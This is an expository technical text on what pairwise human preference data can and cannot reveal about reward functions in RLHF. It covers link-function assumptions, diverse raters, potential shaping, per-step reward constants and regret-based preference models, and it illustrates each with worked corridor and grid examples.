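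Now suppose one action leads to the first state with probability 0.61 and to the third with probability 0.39, while another leads to the second state for certain. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic returns and +0.005 under the others, so the better action depends on the link. (The published proof swaps the two probabilities, which would make the certain action better under both.) This happens only when the chance of reaching the first state is between about 0.60 and 0.62. The example proves that perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities may not be enough to identify the better action, but choosing the wrong one here loses little return.

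Statisticians can avoid choosing a link if they assume more about the items. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) uses measured features of each comparison and leaves the noise distribution unspecified. It sets one item's score to 0 and one coefficient to 1, which fixes the level and the unit by convention. In simulations, its estimates were less biased than those from a Bradley–Terry fit when the noise was not logistic, but usually more biased when it was.

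### People who want different things

So far we have assumed that everyone has the same return function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers people whose return functions differ. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the other users.

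To put numbers on it, let 80% of users value an answer that mentions the grant 1 point less than one that doesn't, and let 20% value it 10 points more. On average the mention is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. If every user follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the answer with the mention wins a share of

0.8 × σ(−1) + 0.2 × σ(10) = 0.415.

A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives a difference of −0.34. Each user's answers fit the model perfectly, but the pooled estimate has the wrong sign because the link function flattens out for large differences. A user who gains 10 points adds hardly more to the winning share than one who gains 5.

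Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters compare all pairs of options equally often, the scores fitted to their pooled comparisons rank the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda voting rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. This differs from maximising the raters' average utility, though a developer might prefer it because the average gives great weight to a few people with extreme preferences.

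The same thing happens when raters apply different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. When they estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end, the rate fell to 13.4%.

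Better statistics can't recover the average from single answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove this with a population in which every comparison is a tie. With β = 5, suppose that about 20% of people value one option at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special option has an average value of 0.20, and the rest have 0.08. Yet every pair splits 50–50, so if each person answers once, the data contain no clue as to which option is special. When there are many options, the best possible average value can exceed what any method guarantees by a factor of

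(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 for β = 5.

Many answers from the same person would help, because they reveal that person's own return differences. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many it takes. Their estimators depend on the following series for the log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

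With d answers from one person about one pair, a learner can form an estimate whose average equals the sum of the first d terms. For a true difference of 1 and β = 1, the estimate averages 0.46 with one answer per person, 0.82 with three and 0.99 with ten. The bias shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value that the learner needs to resolve. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can use fewer repeats than this, up to a constant factor.

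The result assumes that β is known and that each repeat is an independent draw, but a person who remembers a previous answer will probably give it again. Existing data also contain too few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that the public comparison site LM Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user and spread over different prompts. Rankings might carry more information than pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers.

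### Attention and defaults

Even a single rater with fixed values may notice some differences more easily than others. A factual error in a fluent answer can matter greatly and still escape attention. Xing models the log-odds of a choice between i and j as

ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

where R is the return the rater would assign after full consideration, βᵢⱼ measures the attention the pair receives, and ηᵢⱼ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first answer shown. If attention is the same for all pairs and there are no defaults, this is the Bradley–Terry model with an unknown β.

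When attention varies, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority picks the better answer in every comparison. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with returns of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows one version with no defaults.

| Pair | Return difference | Attention β | Probability that the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.599 |
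| B and C | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |

If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit scores A at 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. B scores highest because its flaws relative to A are hard to see, while its advantage over C is obvious. The Borda count gives the same order, since A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%.

A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. Xing proves that for any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, any returns and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the probabilities exactly. Log-odds of 1 could come from a difference of 1 with full attention, a difference of 10 with a tenth of the attention, or a difference of −2 with a default of 3. An even split could mean that two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed how they differ. Telling these explanations apart requires restrictions on the model or evidence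 beyond the choices, such as response times.

Uneven attention can be detected in raters' answers because it usually breaks the rule that log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Xing tested this rule on 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. The best single set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single return function for the pooled votes, but the misfit is small, and the result weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also mix many users and prompts, which can break the rule without any lapse of attention. Votes can also pass the test when the scores are wrong. For example, if raters consistently like a familiar format, this adds a fixed bonus to the score of each answer in that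 format, and the log-odds still add up to zero around every cycle.

### Conclusions that survive a doubtful link

The constant cancels whatever the shape of the link, and the order of the returns can also be learned without knowing that shape. If one return function underlies all the answers, and the better option in any pair wins more than half the time, the majority choices give the order. This order is enough to choose the best answer to a single prompt, or the best complete trajectory when each action has only one possible result. Majorities still give the order when attention varies from pair to pair, provided that there are no defaults and every pair gets some attention. In Xing's example, a learner that counted majorities would correctly rank A first, so the error comes from the Bradley–Terry fit.

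Choosing between risky actions, or between policies that do well on different prompts, also requires the sizes of the return differences. For one return function, Wang and colleagues prove that a known link is sufficient if its slope stays above a positive bound over the full range of possible differences. The number of answers their guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of that bound. The logistic link has a slope of 0.197 at a difference of 1 but only 0.000017 at a difference of 11, which is why the gamble was so hard to settle with β = 1.

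*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) goes further and allows the link to be unknown. Its method learns a policy without first recovering the rewards, and aims for the highest expected reward within a limited distance of a reference policy. Its guarantees assume that the set of candidate policies contains the best one, which partly replaces the assumption that the link is known.

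Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in a mixed population, the pooled ranking agrees with the ranking by average value if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because people disagree mainly about one kind of answer. Pooling is also less risky when people's differences are small relative to the noise, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so averaging the choices is almost the same as averaging the differences. With values between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the factor that Gölz and colleagues derive falls from 2.5 to 1.08, and they show that a voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves it.

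## Which step rewards produce the same return differences

A program that trains a robot usually needs a reward for every step as well as a return for every trajectory. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine much less about step rewards than about returns. The corridor has nine possible steps, because the robot can drive forward, slip or wait from each of three positions. A slip or a wait adds a step to the walk, so its reward can be found through comparisons with the direct walk. But every complete walk contains each of the three forward steps exactly once, so their rewards cancel in every comparison. Their rewards could be −1, −1 and 4, or 9, −31 and 24, or a million each, and people would make the same choices.

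### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described the general pattern in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help a machine learn faster and can go badly wrong. In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned the reward for approaching the goal on every lap.

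The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to add the discounted change in potential to the reward of each step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, a step towards the goal then earns a bonus that the step back cancels, so going round in a circle earns no net bonus. The potential must be zero at terminal states, where episodes end.

To see what this does to returns, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

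[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to its two ends. For a complete trajectory the final term vanishes too. Either the episode ends in a terminal state with potential zero, or it continues for ever and γⁿ shrinks to nothing. This leaves

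R′(τ) = R(τ) − Φ(s₀).

If all the initial states have the same potential, potential shaping changes every return by the same amount, so it cannot be detected by comparing complete trajectories.

The table shows two shaped versions of the corridor's reward function, with γ = 1. It lists the potentials of the positions three, two and one cells from the door, in that order.

| | Original | Potentials 0, 10, −20 | Potentials 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 |
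|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from three cells away | −1 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Forward from two cells away | −1 | −31 | 0.25 |
| Forward to the door | 4 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Any wait or slip | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Return of the direct walk | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Return with one wait | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Return with two waits | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |

The returns of neighbouring walks differ by 1 in every column. The middle column has the original returns because the robot's initial state has potential 0, although that column's step rewards make the second cell look very bad.

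Each potential in the last column is the expected return of a robot that starts at that position and always drives. With these potentials, the robot gets a small reward for each advance instead of one large reward at the door, and an attempt to drive earns 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0 on average. Klassen points out that if the potentials equal the best achievable expected returns, every state has an optimal value of zero, which makes learning easy. In a grid-world experiment in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), a move succeeded with probability 0.8, as in the corridor, and each state's potential was its distance to the goal divided by −0.8. The paper reports that such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

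With discounting, even the sign of a step's reward can be unidentifiable. If γ = 0.9 and the potentials are again 0, 10 and −20, waiting next to the door earns −1 + 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 1 instead of the original −1. The returns are still 1.34 for the direct walk and 0.21 for the walk with one wait. Someone who inspected these step rewards might conclude that people like the robot to wait outside the door.

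### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data are noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, shaping of this kind is the only ambiguity left in the rewards of steps that can occur. They consider tasks with finitely many states and actions and a discount strictly between 0 and 1, and they treat a finished episode as staying forever in a terminal state where the reward is always 0. A step is possible if the environment can produce it, and reachable if it can also occur in an episode that begins in an initial state. The table gives their results for four kinds of data. These results assume unlimited data and, for the comparisons, answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level.

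| Data | Reward functions r′ that fit as well as r |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of segments of any length | r′ = r for every possible step |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every reachable step, with Φ = 0 at every initial state |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories | r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every reachable step, with Φ = k at every initial state, for any number k |
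| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | r′ = m[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] for every reachable step, with Φ = k at every initial state and any m > 0 |

Rewards for all other steps can take any value. A person who could state the exact return of every complete trajectory would therefore still not settle the step rewards. Replacing those exact returns with comparisons loses just one more number, k, which is the return shift. Choices between lotteries also lose the unit. (Noiseless comparisons can reveal still less.)

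The telescoping sum shows that these changes preserve return differences. To show that no other changes do, suppose that R(τ) − R′(τ) equals k for every complete trajectory. Let s be a state that the robot can reach, and fix one path of n steps that leads to it. The return of a trajectory that follows this path is the return of the path plus γⁿ times the return of the continuation after s. The returns under the two reward functions differ by k for the whole trajectory and by a fixed amount for the path. The returns for the continuation must therefore also differ by a fixed amount, no matter what the robot does after s. We call this amount Φ(s).

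Now split a continuation from s into its first step, to s′, and the rest. The disagreement about the continuation is the disagreement about that step plus γ times the disagreement about the rest:

Φ(s) = r(s, a, s′) − r′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′).

Rearranging gives the formula for potential shaping. In the corridor with γ = 1, going straight on from two cells away earns 3 under the original rewards and −7 under the rewards in the middle column. Waiting once on the way earns 2 and −8, respectively. Both returns are 10 lower under the middle column's rewards, and 10 is the potential of the starting position.

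The ambiguity depends on the initial states because the learner can compare only trajectories that start there. If raters compare only trajectories with the same initial state, Φ can take a different value at each initial state, which produces the separate constants for separate contexts. Adding initial states narrows the ambiguity if raters also compare trajectories that start in different ones. For example, if the robot could start at any of its three positions and raters compared walks from different starts, the three potentials would have to be equal, so only the reward for the step to the door would remain unknown.

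### Why segments reveal more

A segment can stop anywhere, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't have to vanish, and the potentials affect comparisons between segments that end in different states. For example, a rater could compare a single step forward from three cells away with a single wait in the same place. Both earn −1 under the original rewards, so the rater should choose each half the time. In the middle column, the step earns 9 and the wait earns −1, so under those rewards the rater should almost always choose the step.

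Comparing single steps with one another determines their rewards up to a constant added to every step's reward. Also comparing a step with the empty segment, whose return is known to be 0, determines that constant.

The learner can also find the per-step shift from two non-empty segments of different lengths. Adding c to every reward raises the return of a one-step segment by c and that of a two-step segment by c(1 + γ), so the difference between them changes by γc. With γ = 1, a rater would choose one wait over two with probability 0.731, and the learner could infer that a wait has a reward of −1 without asking anyone to judge an empty segment. This works only if the rater judges the total, because someone who judges the segments by their average quality would see no difference.

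When all segments have the same length, comparisons can leave the reward ambiguous by more than a constant added to every step. Suppose a robot shuttles between two rooms, rewards are undiscounted, and raters compare only two-step clips. Every clip contains one trip in each direction, so adding 5 to the reward for each outward trip and subtracting 5 from the reward for each trip back does not change any clip's return. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of limits on segment length as an open problem.

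### A constant added to every step

In a discounted task that never ends, a per-step shift of c is itself a case of potential shaping. Give every state the potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ). The extra reward for each step is then

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c.

With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the potential is −10 everywhere, and every return rises by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect this shift.

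The equivalence fails when a task has terminal states. After an episode ends, the robot stays in the terminal state with a reward of 0 per step, and a nonzero potential there would change that reward to (γ − 1)Φ. If the door has potential 0 and the three positions have potential −10, shaping adds 1 to each ordinary step but 10 to the step that reaches the door. That 10 is the discounted sum of the 1 that step would otherwise get and the 1s that would follow it in an endless task.

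Adding 1 to the reward at every step without this final adjustment raises the return of the three-step direct walk by 2.71 and the return of the four-step walk with one wait by 3.44. The gap between them shrinks by 0.73, so the shift can be detected by comparing complete trajectories. The shift also raises the returns of longer episodes more, which can change the best policy.

Without discounting, −c/(1 − γ) has no finite value, and the theory needs an extra condition. Klassen requires every policy to reach the terminal state with probability 1. A robot that waits forever in the corridor violates this condition, but its return is minus infinity in every column of the table above, so waiting is still the worst choice.

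### A test for whether the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues propose a test. Take all the reward functions that fit the data equally well, and use each of them to compute whatever the learner needs. The ambiguity is harmless if the answer is always the same. Let f(r) be the data that a reward function r would produce, and g(r) the result the learner wants. The condition is that for any two reward functions,

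f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

Suppose the learner wants the best policy for the environment in which people compared the trajectories. Averaging R′(τ) = R(τ) − Φ(s₀) over the trajectories of a policy gives

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The policy doesn't choose the initial state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves their order. In the corridor, always driving has an expected return of 1.25 and tossing a coin has −2.5. With the potentials in the last column, these returns become 0 and −3.75, so driving is still ahead by 3.75. Shaping also preserves the order of actions within each state, because it lowers the expected return of every action by Φ(s).

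Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore pass the test, as do the other three kinds of data in the table of results. They don't determine rewards for unreachable steps, but a robot in the same environment never takes those steps. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless we know more about the environment, we can't be sure that adding any other function of the step to the rewards will leave the best policy unchanged.

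Finding the best policy in one known environment takes even less information. If the reward for each wait were −5 instead of −1, driving would still be best, but the probability that people choose the direct walk over the walk with one wait would rise from 0.731 to 0.993. Comparisons can therefore distinguish between these two reward functions, although the robot should behave the same way under both.

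The test also ranks data sources by how informative they are. One source is at least as informative as another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does. Comparisons of segments come first, then exact returns, comparisons of complete trajectories and choices between lotteries. Demonstrations by an expert who usually but not always picks the best action rank below comparisons of complete trajectories. They cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same.

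For example, we could add 1 to the reward for driving forward and subtract 4 from the reward for slipping. Driving succeeds 80% of the time, so its average reward changes by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, and the expert would behave as before. A rater who compares complete walks would respond differently, because a slip would now lower the return by 5. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, demonstrations in the same environment would add nothing, though they can help when data are scarce.

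Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity in the reward when each rules out something the other leaves open. Exact returns allow some shaping but don't allow reward to move between an action's possible outcomes, while exact expected returns for every action in every state allow that movement but no shaping. Together they determine the reward of every reachable step.

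### When the environment changes

Designers often train a robot in a simulator and then use it in the real world, where the same action can have different consequences. Suppose they learn a robot's reward function from demonstrations with good wheels, and the wheels then wear out, so that driving succeeds only half the time. One function that fits the demonstrations gives 19 for driving forward from the starting position and −81 for slipping there. With good wheels the average is 0.8 × 19 − 0.2 × 81 = −1, which is correct, but with worn wheels it is −31. If γ = 0.9, waiting forever gives a return of −10 and driving gives about −56, so the robot never leaves, although under the true rewards it should still drive.

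Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of error has no limit. For any choice of average rewards for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and produces exactly those averages in the new environment. The rewards for each such action's outcomes must satisfy two linear equations, one that keeps the old average and one that sets the new one. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

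This theorem applies to any data that a learner could compute from the expected returns of actions, including expert policies. It doesn't apply to comparisons of complete trajectories, because a learner can use those to separate the penalty for a slip from the reward for moving forward. These comparisons determine the rewards of reachable steps up to shaping, and the formula for shaping contains no transition probabilities. So if the wheels slip more often but no new steps become possible, a reward function that fits unlimited comparisons still leads to the best policy.

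Rewards learned from comparisons can go wrong on a step that never occurred in training. Worn wheels might let the robot roll backwards, and no comparison from the old corridor restricts the reward for that step. A neural network might assign it 50, and the robot would then gain reward by rolling back and driving up again. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states are very different from those in training, the learned rewards depend mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

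Changing the discount can be just as harmful. In the discounted example with potentials 0, 10 and −20, waiting next to the door earned 1 and stepping to the door earned 24. With γ = 0.9, waiting next to the door for ever is worth 10, so the robot does better to go through. With γ = 0.99, waiting there for ever is worth 100, and this becomes the best policy. The original reward function does not have this problem, but the two reward functions fit the same comparisons only if the discount is 0.9.

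Assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action, and not on the next state, reduces the ambiguity. Reward then cannot be shifted between outcomes of the same action, so the theorem about new dynamics no longer applies. In the corridor, this assumption also removes all potential shaping, because driving forward and slipping are outcomes of the same action and must earn the same reward. Comparisons show that a slip lowers the return by 1, so the learner assigns −1 to every attempt to drive, including the one that reaches the door. This fits every comparison of complete walks, but the assumption has set the bonus of 5 to zero, a value that nothing in people's answers supports.

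### Finite data, larger state spaces and imperfect raters

All these theorems assume unlimited data, and approaching the strongest result in practice would take a lot of it. For example, measuring the reward for the final step to the door with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 5,700 comparisons with an empty segment.

The restriction to finitely many states is less serious. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for demonstrations in much more general spaces, including those with continuous positions and speeds. It shows that the reward function is identifiable up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for steps that the expert takes with probability zero. For comparisons, the argument about continuations doesn't depend on the number of states, although in an endless task the potentials must stay bounded for the final term to vanish.

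An incorrect preference model is a bigger concern. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how behaviour reflects preferences will ever be free of error. The telescoping sum depends on a constant discount, but they mention evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means that the discount changes from one step to the next. Suppose a rater gives successive steps weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and compares the direct walk with a walk that begins with a wait. The rater chooses the direct walk with probability 0.66 under the original rewards and 0.91 under those in the middle column. A learner that knew the weights could tell the two reward functions apart, but one that assumed a constant discount would misinterpret the rater's choices.

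Raters may also be mistaken about what happened. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider AI systems too capable for people to evaluate reliably. They propose modelling what the evaluator believes the system did, and they analyse the ambiguity that remains when the learner interprets the feedback this way.

Finally, people may care about several objectives without combining them into a single number. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters call two trajectories incomparable, for instance when one car drives faster and the other more safely. In their model, each objective has its own return. The sum of the return differences determines how strongly the rater favours one trajectory, and a wider spread among the differences makes "incomparable"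 more likely.

If there are two objectives and their returns are linear in known features, sufficiently varied comparisons identify the separate returns except for which objective is which and how large the conflict between them is. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of returns fit the comparisons. For example, a trajectory that is better than another by 3 on one objective and equal on the other two produces the same answers as one that is better by 2 on two objectives and worse by 1 on the third, because both the sum and the spread of the differences are the same. The learner therefore cannot always tell whether an improvement on one objective makes another worse. Drago and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest expected sum is the same for every set of returns that fits the comparisons, so the learner can still find that policy.

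## When the missing constant changes the best policy

Adding a constant to every return never changes which policy is best, but adding one to the reward for every step can, because longer episodes collect it more often. Comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine this per-step constant. A robot trained on a reward that fits people's answers perfectly can therefore still learn to stay away from its goal if reaching it ends the episode.

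### Two routes to a goal

Suppose a robot on a grid can reach its goal by a 3-step route or a 10-step route. Its moves always succeed, there is no discounting, and every step earns −1. The table shows how a return shift of 100 and a per-step shift of 2 each change the returns.

| Behaviour | Original return | 100 added to every return | 2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-step route | −3 | 97 | 3 |
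| 10-step route | −10 | 90 | 10 |
| Circling forever | falls without limit | falls without limit | rises without limit |

A return shift changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. A per-step shift of c has a different effect:

J′(π) = J(π) + c E[T],

where T is the number of steps in an episode under policy π. Adding 2 to every step turns a charge for time into a payment for it. The long route now beats the short one, and circling forever beats both. In the corridor, the same shift raises the expected return of always driving from 1.25 to 8.75 and that of tossing a coin from −2.5 to 12.5, so the slower policy comes out ahead.

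Discounting limits the problem but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the short route returns 2.71, the long route 6.51 and circling forever 10. A bonus of more than 9 at the goal would make the robot go there. Without discounting, no bonus is large enough, because the robot can always earn more by circling longer and collecting the bonus later.

Knox and colleagues note that a per-step shift is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, as in tasks that run for a fixed number of steps or never end. The shift then raises all the returns from that state equally. In a discounted task that never ends, it amounts to shaping with a constant potential. In tasks that stop when the machine succeeds or fails, trajectories from the same state usually differ in length.

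### Which comparisons reveal the reward per step

Every two-step clip from the grid has a return of −2 under the original rewards and 2 after the per-step shift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose each clip in a pair half the time in both cases. The shift also cancels out when steps earn different rewards, as long as the clips have the same length. Knox and colleagues therefore describe the choice between such reward functions as arbitrary. The data provide no basis for preferring the one that sends the robot to the goal.

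Comparing complete trajectories of different lengths reveals the constant. If each step earns a, the short route returns 3a and the long one 10a, a difference of −7a. People would choose the short route with probability 0.9991 if a is −1 and 0.0009 if a is 1, so a single answer almost determines the sign of a. Answers are less one-sided when the two trajectories differ by only one step, which makes it easier to measure a precisely.

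A fixed bonus at the end of every episode is a return shift. It adds the same amount to every trajectory's return, so it cancels in comparisons and doesn't change the best policy. If the robot could also end the episode at a second exit with a different bonus, the difference between the bonuses could change the best policy, and comparisons between trajectories that end at different exits would reveal it.

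The difficulty thus comes from comparing short clips of equal length, which people find easier to judge than whole episodes. Learning the reward per step from such clips is still possible but requires an extra assumption.

### Fixing the reward after the end

Knox and colleagues, like Skalse and colleagues, assume that a finished episode stays forever in a terminal, or absorbing, state whose reward is fixed at 0. Their remedy is to include some clips in which the episode ends early and the machine spends the remaining steps in that state.

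For example, a three-step clip might show the robot entering the goal on its first step and then doing nothing for two steps. Only the first step has the unknown reward a, so the clip's return is a, compared with 3a for a clip of three ordinary steps. People who judge clips by their returns would choose the first clip with probability 0.881 if a is −1 and 0.119 if a is 1.

Knox and colleagues tested the remedy in a delivery game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The van loses 1 point for each move, or 2 on brick. It gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Coins add 1 point and roadblocks subtract 1. They scored each learned policy on a scale where 0 is as good as choosing moves at random and 1 is optimal.

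With all 1,812 human answers, a learner that assumed people judged clips by their returns found a near-optimal policy. Without the pairs containing clips that ended early, its score fell to −12.7. A score this low is hard to explain unless the van often kept driving for a very long time, since even hitting a sheep loses only 50 points. Leaving out clips that ended early also made this learner worse in tests with simulated answers on 100 random grids.

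The remedy assumes that raters assign zero value to what happens after the episode ends, but they may not. Knox and colleagues mention that finishing one task may free the robot to do another. Suppose a rater expects this new work to be worth 0.5 per step. A learner that fixes the value of that time at 0 will infer a reward of −1.5 for an ordinary step instead of −1, which is harmless in this grid. But if the rater imagines the finished robot blocking a doorway, valued at −2 per step, the learner will infer a reward of 1 for an ordinary step. The robot will then avoid the goal, even if someone would have moved it out of the doorway at once.

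An older practice is to make all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. If every episode lasts 20 steps, a per-step shift of c adds 20c to every return, so the best policy stays the same. The designer must still decide what happens if the robot reaches the goal on step 3. It could stand still for 17 steps or start again from a new position, and the best policy may depend on which. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers adopted fixed lengths partly because return-based learning did badly without them. They ask researchers who use fixed lengths to explain what bias this introduces.

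### Judging decisions instead of returns

Suppose one clip shows the robot starting three cells from the goal and taking two steps towards it, and another shows it starting from the same cell and taking two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the first clip and propose a model in which people judge the quality of the robot's decisions.

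The model uses two standard quantities. V\*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment adds up how much each action falls short:

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)].

Each term is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The negative of a term, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the optimal advantage of the action, written A\*(s, a). The preference model keeps the logistic link but gives it a difference in regret:

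P(segment 1 ≻ segment 2) = σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1).

In the grid, moving towards the goal has zero regret. The robot that moves away takes two steps and ends up five steps from the goal, so it needs seven steps in total instead of three, and its regret is 4. The model predicts that people choose the first clip with probability 0.982.

When each action has only one possible result, the values of the states in between cancel, and regret simplifies to

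V\*(start) − [return + V\*(end)].

A rater who follows this formula credits a clip for where it ends and adjusts for where it began. If two complete trajectories start in the same state, these extra terms are equal, so the formula gives the same predictions as the return model.

When outcomes depend on chance, judging a decision is different from judging its result. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) distinguish regret from the change in expected return. A clip's change in expected return is its return plus V\*(end) − V\*(start), where V\* is the best expected return from a state. The table applies both measures to one-step clips from the corridor that start three cells from the door. V\* is 1.25 at that starting cell and 2.5 one cell closer to the door.

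| What the robot does | Return | Change in expected return | Negative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives and moves forward | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drives and slips | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Waits | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A rater who judges results treats a slip like a wait, because both leave the robot where it was. A rater who judges decisions doesn't count the slip against the robot, since driving was the right choice.

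### Why regret reveals the best policies

Answers based on regret can distinguish the two reward functions for the grid even when all clips have the same length. For example, suppose the robot is next to the goal, γ = 0.9, and people compare a step into the goal with a step away from it. If each step earns −1, entering the goal has zero regret and stepping away has a regret of 1.71, so people choose the step into the goal with probability 0.847. If each step earns 1, circling forever is worth 10 and entering the goal is worth 1. Entering then has a regret of 9 and stepping away has none, so people choose the step into the goal about once in 8,000 answers.

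Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret can determine all the optimal policies. Suppose people compare all pairs of segments of some fixed length an unlimited number of times, and choose the segment with less regret more than half the time. Their answers then rank the segments by regret. The top-ranked segments have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of these segments, because it is possible to keep acting optimally from any state. These segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state.

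Any reward function that fits the answers perfectly must rank the segments in the same order, with the same ones at the top, so it has the same optimal policies. This argument depends only on the order, so it also works when raters make no mistakes or when the learner doesn't know the link function. In the earlier gamble, a rater who judges by regret prefers the better action whether it wins or loses.

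Regret has a fixed zero because every state has at least one optimal action, so the proof recovers enough to act well. It doesn't recover the reward function itself, since potential shaping changes the reward but leaves regret unchanged.

Using the model takes more computation because calculating regret under a candidate reward function requires an optimal policy's value under that function, and the candidate changes throughout training. For the delivery game, Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies and recorded how much of each reward component, such as moves and coins, each policy could be expected to collect. The learner could then compute each policy's value under any candidate by weighting and adding these totals, and it used approximately the highest value as V\*. They describe scaling this method to complex tasks as an open problem.

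### What people did in the delivery game

The human answers came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They first learned the rules of the delivery game by playing it, with rewards presented as dollars gained or lost. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers and kept 50, after removing 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep.

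Regret predicted the remaining answers better than return did. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A third model, with separate weights for the return, the value of the starting state and the value of the final state, had a loss of 0.55. With the weight on return set to 1, its weights were 0.94 for the final state and −0.53 for the starting state. In the regret model these weights are 1 and −1, and in the return model both are 0. People seem to have cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but they adjusted for where it began only about half as much as regret does.

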